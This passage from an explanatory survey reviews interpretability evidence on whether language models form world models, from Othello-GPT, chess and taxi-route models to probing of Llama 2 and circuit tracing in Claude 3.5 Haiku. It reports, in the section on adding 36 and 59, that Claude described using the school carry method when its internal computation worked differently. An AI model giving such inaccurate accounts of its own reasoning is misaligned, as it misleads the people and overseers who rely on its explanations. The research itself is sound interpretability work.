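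They scored the result by counting mistakes. If the altered board allowed ten moves, for example, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves they left out. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

The researchers repeated this with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contains such a position, so the model couldn't have got the right moves from a remembered sequence. This evidence refutes the strong reading of the world-model claim, at least for this model and this game.

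### "Mine" and "yours"

The successful probes had an extra layer of their own. The simplest probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes failed because they classified discs as black or white, whereas Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

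Suppose one number in the model's activity is +1 if the disc on D3 belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. A simple probe for "black" computes a weighted sum, which can't reverse the meaning of +1 every other move, so the probe fails even though the activity contains the information.

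When Nanda and colleagues trained simple probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 to 99.6 percent. They could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer. After they switched a square from "yours" to "mine" this way, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 mistakes. The model was not trained explicitly to represent the board from the current player's side, but doing so suits its task because the same rule then determines which moves are legal for both players.

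The model's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves before the layer where the internal board was complete. Each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game board fills up, so the model may also use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the model was still using it.

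### A board made of local rules

In 2024, researchers traced how Othello-GPT works out the board and found many narrow rules, rather than anything like the short rule in the game's instructions. For example, if A4 has just been played and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule applies only to those squares, and later layers correct the result when it is wrong. Hundreds of other neurons each respond to patterns that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the model relies on many independent rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single general method.

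The heuristics produce a board that is almost always right, and the interventions show that the predicted moves depend on it. The finding therefore concerns how Othello-GPT computes the board, not whether it has one, although critics often present it as an alternative to the view that Othello-GPT has a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of models trained on several versions of the game, says that researchers now use "world model" for an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state. It distinguishes this from an explicit model of how the state changes. Othello-GPT clearly has the first, but its grasp of the rules is more doubtful because it has learned them square by square.

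The network's design partly explains this. A person with a list of moves would replay the game one move at a time, but a network with eight layers can't carry out 60 steps in a row. It has to work out the whole board in a few stages, and applying local rules in parallel is one way to do that.

More than one network learns the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features.

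### Chess and the strength of the players

Othello-GPT gave poorer results when trained on tournament games than on random games, which suggested that models might learn a world only from artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess. The model received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character.

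The larger of two models made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Each of 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying games from memory. Simple probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent on an untrained network.

Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction representing it from the model's internal activity, without changing the text. Only 41 percent of the unmodified model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the model kept trying to move the piece. After the intervention, 92 percent were legal. The intervention also blurred the model's representation of where some other pieces were, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

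The chess model had also learned something about the players' skill. A probe could distinguish weak players from strong ones 90.5 percent of the time, although the text contained no ratings. Karvonen then had the model play Stockfish, a chess program, on its lowest setting. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model won 17 percent of the time. When Karvonen pushed its activity in the direction of high skill, it won 43 percent. After 20 random moves, the players look like beginners, so a good predictor will continue with beginner moves. Michael saw the same problem when testing GPT-2 with the bear, where a worse answer can be a better prediction.

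In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) gave chess models a much harder test. They trained 24 models in different ways and had each one play Black against an adversary that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Every model made illegal moves against it. The model trained in the usual way on 10 million random games did so in 97 percent of its games against the adversary, but in only 17 percent when White played the legal moves to which the model itself gave the highest probability.

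The standard was strict, since a single illegal move made the whole game a failure. A model whose moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time would still fail about 8 percent of games in which it made 40 moves. But a chess program that applies the rules never makes an illegal move, so the models had learned something less reliable than the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of their models, the board a probe recovers does not affect which move the model chooses. They let an adversary choose moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. In all 12 models trained on random games, this caused fewer illegal moves than random play did. Their results may conflict with Karvonen's partly because they read the board from the last layer, where the network has largely settled on a move, whereas Karvonen found it most clearly about three-quarters of the way through. The board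 information that remains in the last layer may no longer be used.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned in its own training rather than what the network represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might always be 12 and "ran" always 31. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word.

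They compared this control task with a real one, identifying parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, shows how much of a probe's success could be memorisation:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (weighted sums) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Flexible (one extra layer) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

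The flexible probe looks slightly better if we consider only the first column. But it can learn almost any labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high score. Barez and colleagues still describe this comparison in their November 2026 survey.

The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board holds up against this objection. The flexible probes did badly on an untrained network, simple probes worked once they had the right categories, and the interventions didn't rely on probe scores. Other claims about what models represent have less support.

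### Programs for a robot

Bender and Koller's Java example concerns whether a model could learn what programs do from their text. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) partly tested this with Karel, a teaching language. Their programs moved a robot around an 8-by-8 grid using only five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

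They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. In the training text, each program came after five pairs of grids showing the spaces before and after it ran, with one token for each space. The model learned only to predict the next token. Given five new pairs, it wrote a program that produced the right result for all five 92.4 percent of the time.

The text never showed what happens between the first command and the last. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict, from the model's activity as it wrote, where the robot would be at that point, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes did this fairly well, but the activity might contain only a list of the commands so far, from which the probes had learned to compute the robot's state.

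To test this explanation, Jin and Rinard gave the commands different meanings. Random labels wouldn't have worked, because they would also have destroyed the structure of the programs. In one version, they swapped left and right. In another, they gave every command the effect of a different one, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that from the same activity. If the activity encoded only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

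| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the model's activity fits the real meanings better than the invented ones. The differences are modest, though, and the most flexible probe could reconstruct much of an invented world the model had never encountered. Jin and Rinard call their method an intervention, but they changed what the probes had to predict, not the model's activity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model's activity contains information about the robot, but weaker evidence that the model uses it.

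The grids also make this task easier than the Java example, which excluded all inputs and outputs. It is closer to learning from unit tests, which Bender and Koller thought a learner could use only with a developer's help. This model learned what the commands do without such help, as expected from Michael's argument. The grids were random, so the model couldn't have relied on how programmers tend to choose test cases.

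Without the grids, the model could have learned nothing about the commands, because Jin and Rinard had put the programs together at random. Bender and Koller are right that a model can learn about a world from text only if that world has left traces in the text. Ordinary text is full of such traces, unlike a random list of commands.

### Taxi routes and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NE, E". Some models learned from the shortest route for each trip, some from slightly varied shortest routes, and some from random walks through the streets.

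The models scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100 percent of their next turns were legal, and 97 percent of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. Probes identified the current intersection correctly at least 91 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect-4 to show why making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

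Vafa and colleagues based their own tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, any continuation open to one is open to the other. A model that accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other is treating one place as two, which the researchers call a failure of compression. The opposite mistake is to treat two places as one by missing continuations that are possible from only one of them. The researchers also tested what happens when a detour sometimes replaces the model's chosen turn with another legal one.

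| Trained on | Compression (perfect = 1) | Telling places apart (perfect = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers then tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they randomly changed some of the directions in correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

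They applied the same tests to Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed and the one trained on tournament games failed, although the two had looked similar on simpler measures.

### The map inside the taxi model

A drawing based on a model's routes shows what the model does but may not show what it has stored. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could identify nearly every intersection from the model's internal activity. To test whether the model used the map, they subtracted from that activity the direction representing the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In a sample of 200 cases, the model's next move was right for the new location 93 percent of the time. It was never right without the edit, and was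 right 8 percent of the time with random intersections. The model also had a kind of compass that tracked the direction of the destination.

They traced the errors to how the network stores the map. It packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activity, so the directions representing them overlap, and a signal for one corner partly activates others. On long trips the signal for the true position weakens, until the signal for a wrong corner is sometimes stronger and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that corner. Vafa and colleagues' trips were typically 32 moves long, compared with 9 in training.

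Even when the model failed the compression test, its activity showed the same, correct intersection after both routes in all the pairs Beckmann and colleagues examined. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1. A model can evidently represent a map well and still often fail to keep track of its position on it.

This defence doesn't extend to the other models. In those trained on shortest or varied shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 to 17 percent of the intersections. Both models represented compass directions but had hardly any map of the city. Yet the shortest-route model found the best route 97 percent of the time, so it performed excellently on its training task despite its poor map.

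Shortest routes keep reusing the same streets, while random walks also cover streets that drivers would normally avoid. The network's design matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task and found that adding layers helped a great deal, while widening them hardly helped. It's still unclear exactly what in the data leads a network to form a map, and *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that most of these tasks are too complex to show it.

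### Orbits without gravity

Guerzhoy compared the octopus to astronomers, who predicted the planets' movements long before they understood them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a neural network to predict the next positions, which it did almost perfectly.

They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A model that had worked out the orbits from Newton's law should need few examples to learn this. But its forces were badly wrong, and a program that searches for formulas found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these laws made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),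 which doesn't involve distance.

The result shows that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the model had learned nothing about orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows an ellipse, and a model that can continue an ellipse doesn't need to compute forces. Johannes Kepler correctly described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton. A planet's mass also hardly affects its path, so the positions contain little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula.

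In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a further reason in how the positions were turned into tokens. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network initially treated neighbouring intervals as unrelated. It never fully learned which ones were close together, and without accurate distances it couldn't have found a law that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues gave the network plain numbers instead and added noise during training, it learned to fit ellipses.

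To get forces, they let the network see only the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*Δ*t*²,

where *r* now stands for position and *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse, so the network needs something that does the work of *a*, and Liu and colleagues found representations of force in it. The same kind of network can therefore end up with Kepler's description or with Newton's, depending on how much of the past it can use.

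Vafa and colleagues also suggest, based on Othello, that their results arose because models lump together situations with the same possible continuations. When they trained Othello models further to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true ones. The taxi model also did this at first, grouping intersections by which turns they allow. Later in training, it learned to distinguish the intersections within each group, presumably because two corners with the same exits lead to different places.

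### From a board to a language

The interventions on Othello-GPT and the taxi model undermine the argument that a system trained only on sequences can't form a model of what produced them, which is the general argument for the strong reading of the world-model claim. The taxi models trained on shortest routes also give reason to doubt that a system must have such a model if it predicts well. Researchers therefore have to examine a particular network to find out what it has learned.

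None of this affects the modest reading, that a model has no contact with the world except through text. Othello-GPT would have learned the same thing if its 60 tokens had stood for moves in another game with the same structure. Philosophers dispute whether a matching structure is enough for meaning, and the answer determines whether the model's internal board is about Othello.

Showing that a model represents a board also falls well short of showing that it understands. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought the Othello work supported the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and on that basis credited them with a degree of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) objects that calling a representation a world model doesn't establish that the model understands. If "understanding" means only that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves, the evidence supports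 it, but only for Othello.

Language differs from these games in ways that could make a world model harder to learn. A list of Othello moves determines the board, whereas a news report leaves out most of the situation it describes and may be false. Predicting legal Othello moves is hard without keeping track of the discs, but a model can often guess the next word of a story from the phrase before it. People also write with a purpose, so their text is more like a tournament game or a taxi driver's usual route than a random walk, and models learned least about the world from such purposeful data. Karvonen's chess model shows that enough of this data can make up for the problem, at least when the world is as small as a chessboard.

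The differences also affect what researchers can find. They knew that Othello has a board and what could be on each square, but they still began with the wrong categories. Nobody has a list of everything a novel describes, so a failed probe on a chatbot could mean that the model lacks the information or that researchers looked for the wrong categories.

Vafa and colleagues tried their compression test on large language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "Ann is in seat 1 and Cal is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a definite answer but scored only 0.21 on this test. Much stronger models have appeared since. The test also measured only which statements GPT-4 accepted, so, as with the taxi routes, it can't show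 whether the model had no coherent picture of the seats or had one and failed to use it.

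## What happens inside a large language model when it answers?

Researchers look inside large models trained on ordinary text in two main ways. Some pick one kind of information, such as where cities are, and train probes to find it in the model's internal states. Others start from a particular answer and trace which internal states led to it. In both cases, the best test is to change a state and see how the answer changes. If a model used only associations between word forms, the change might garble its answer, but there would be no reason to expect the new answer to be correct for a different city or number.

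### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 models, which had only been pretrained. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through each model, recorded the activity at the last token of each name, and trained simple probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same with places in the United States and New York City, and with three sets of dates. The table shows how well the probes did on names not used to train them. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

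| What the probe predicted | Names | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Death of a historical figure | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release of a song, film or book | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication of a news headline | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

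The scores are high, but the map might exist only in the probe. If a model stored only which country each place is in, a probe could still learn from its training examples where each country lies, and then put every Spanish town in the middle of Spain. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then used them to locate that country's places. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location than the place itself. With the largest model, the average share rose from 7 to 16 percent when the country was left out of training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, because a model that stores a hierarchy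 of regions could also produce this result.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It repeated the test with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. These vectors also contain some of the information about coordinates. For example, places whose vectors are more similar to those for "dengue" or "madagascar" tend to lie further south. A probe can therefore recover some geography from which words occur near each other, as a defender of the stochastic parrot account would expect.

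Interventions give better evidence that a model uses such information. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama 2 7B that tracks release dates. Fixing it at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers pushed a model's activity away from a city's correct coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. The paper objects that the researchers counted true answers as successes, although training had rewarded these models only for probable ones. This objection matters more for what the model's internal states represent than for whether the model uses them.

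Even so, a large model probably combines separate facts about places when needed, rather than consulting anything like an atlas. Suppose a text states that the mill is north of the inn and the inn is north of the church. A reader could place all three on a mental map straight away, or remember the two facts and combine them only when asked about the mill and the church. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models mostly use the second method. Models with more than about ten billion weights could infer unstated relations, even between invented names, by combining stored links between pairs. When the researchers altered those links, the models' behaviour changed to match, as predicted.

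*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also found spatial information that affects a model's answers, but the information soon faded, and different kinds of spatial task involved mostly different features. These interventions refute the strong reading of the world-model claim for the models and tasks they cover, but the world models they reveal are piecemeal.

### How circuit tracing works

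A probe can detect only what a researcher has thought to look for. Anthropic's circuit tracing method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, requires fewer guesses about what to look for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce the neurons' behaviour with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which might be passages about Texas.

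For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They dropped the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or strengthened groups of features in Claude itself and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

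### From Dallas to Austin

Claude correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized that answer, or it could identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then find the capital of Texas.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" probable. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

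The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. Claude therefore reached the answer both by linking two facts and by the kind of shortcut the copying claim describes.

The model may have learned the longer route as two associations, one between Dallas and Texas and another between Texas, "capital" and Austin. But the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, and when the model's representation of Texas is replaced with that of another state, the same mechanism produces that state's capital. A table of word sequences has no intermediate step to replace, so the experiment counts against the strong reading of the copying claim. It also counts against the strong reading of the meaning claim, because the answer depends on which state the model represents.

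A medical example had the same structure. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead.

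### Rhymes chosen before the line

Although Claude produces one token at a time, features for possible rhymes can be active before it starts a line of verse. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and the "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" as Claude completed 25 other poems, and it ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

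They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the method missed some or Claude doesn't always plan.

Studies of open models in 2026 partly confirm the result. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders can't reproduce the Claude experiment because the model isn't public. They tested 23 open models with a simpler method, which adds a vector for a rhyme sound at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when pushed towards "-ight".

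Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal state causes it to produce a later word and also makes it prepare for that word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion weights usually managed this, and suppressing its "accountant" features made it choose "an" less often. The smallest versions always chose "a". In rhyming couplets, even the larger versions often identified the rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

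Ma and Rui (2026) showed in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can mislead by detecting information the model doesn't use. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But when the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a poem with another rhyme, only Google's Gemma 3 27B switched rhymes, up to 63 percent of the time. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line.

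Preparing a word in advance is hard to reconcile with the "haphazard" stitching of the 2021 definition, at least in the models that do it. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because a rhyme is itself a matter of form. (Whether such planning could amount to intent is a separate question.)

### One concept in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs had a similar structure in all three languages. Of the 27 features in the shared part, 20 were active in all three prompts. Other features represented which language was being used.

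The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude answered French prompts with a French synonym and Chinese prompts with a Chinese one. Replacing the features for smallness with ones for heat gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they replaced the language features, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

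Lindsey and colleagues then compared whole paragraphs with their translations. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large between languages with different scripts. The shared features still connect more strongly to English words than to words in other languages.

This is the study's clearest evidence against the strong reading of the meaning claim. "Small", "petit" and "小" have no letters in common, so a state that has the same function for all three can't simply stand for one word form. A defender could reply that the three words occur in similar contexts, which is how translation systems can learn from unpaired text. That explains where the shared state comes from, but it also means the model has gone from separate forms to something they have in common.

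### Refusing by default

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it had no record of him. The graph suggests that Claude declines to answer by default. Features for being unable to answer become active whenever a user asks something, and a familiar name suppresses them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for a known person switched them off, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened those known-person features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

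The mechanism also explains some false answers, and it resembles the one Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-person features were active because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

This case fits the stochastic parrot account better than the others, because Claude relied on a name being familiar rather than on whether it had the fact. But the mechanism does more than associate words, because it controls whether Claude answers at all. It is also incomplete, since strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

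### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum as something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in school. The graph showed the two parallel paths and no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The stochastic parrot account therefore describes Claude's explanation well, since the explanation is what people usually write and has little to do with how Claude got the answer, but it doesn't describe the calculation.

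The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). Claude used the feature to predict the year, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised sum would be of little use here unless the model had also worked out that predicting the year required addition.

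### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found similar shortcuts in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They gave the models problems such as 226 − 68 and looked for the neurons that affect the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Each neuron tends to respond to a simple numerical pattern and make certain answers more probable. One, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180.

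A few such rules together can identify an answer. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results leaving a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. In the real model, each neuron just raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest probability.

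The researchers could classify 91 percent of the important neurons by pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems with that pattern from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Wrong answers occurred because the rules that applied gave the correct answer too little support, not because too few rules applied.

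Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memory of whole problems. These heuristics respond to numerical value, which would be unnecessary if a model only repeated familiar sums. But such narrow rules can fail on one sum and succeed on the next, which would produce some of the brittleness that the copying claim predicts.

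The finding is limited because the researchers chose the categories themselves and studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the rules depend on wording. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and found a core set of neurons that the models needed for all three versions. When a model solved one version but failed another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activity may already contain the right answer, so the neurons' importance in all three versions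 is better evidence that the rules concern numbers and not phrases.

Nobody has yet fully explained how models handle carrying. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the carried digit from the activity of Olmo 3 7B, but changing that activity rarely changed the answer as it should have. The most successful method produced the complete predicted answer in 8 of 64 cases, and patching never did. According to Dalton, no earlier study has found a part of a model that changes one digit and correctly updates the carry either. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests that models store carries as a continuous, noisy quantity rather than as separate yes-or-no values. If so, researchers may have been looking for the wrong thing, as they were when they looked for black and white discs in Othello.

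Dalton also examined addition that the model wrote out step by step. After reinforcement learning, blocking the model's access to its written statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking random statements did. A model can therefore use the school method when it writes out its steps but rely on something else when it answers immediately.

### Steps and shortcuts together

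The evidence fits a mixture of abstract steps and shallow shortcuts better than either alone. The answer to the Dallas prompt shows both. When Claude adds numbers, it combines memorised one-digit sums with a rough estimate, and it reuses the result in tables and references. Its refusals depend on familiarity but also involve a general state for being unable to answer.

But a mixture could explain almost any result unless researchers can say when each part dominates, and nobody knows the proportions. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose to present successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens. Some interventions needed activity several times stronger than normal, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute.

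The method also left out attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. In the French version of the "small" prompt, an important step ran through attention, so the graph couldn't explain it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since added attention to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from several organisations have also replicated and extended the work. But most of these studies cover small or older models on short prompts, and the balance may differ in current models that reason at length.

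### Is it still only form?

Defenders of the stochastic parrot account can accept all these findings and reply that the model still learned its internal structure from form. Llama 2's only contact with Dallas and Madagascar was through text. The results from static word vectors support this reply, since they show how much geographic information is in the way people use words.

The reply is right about where the structure comes from, and swapping features can't refute it, because Claude would answer "Sacramento" whether its California features were about California or merely stood in the right relations to its other features. So the modest readings of the meaning and world-model claims could still be true.

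But the reply differs considerably from the original description, in which form meant the observable side of language. A state that the model uses in three languages, or that represents a diagnosis nobody has mentioned, isn't observable in the text. If such states count as form because a model derived them from text, then working with form alone includes combining facts, translating concepts and doing approximate arithmetic.
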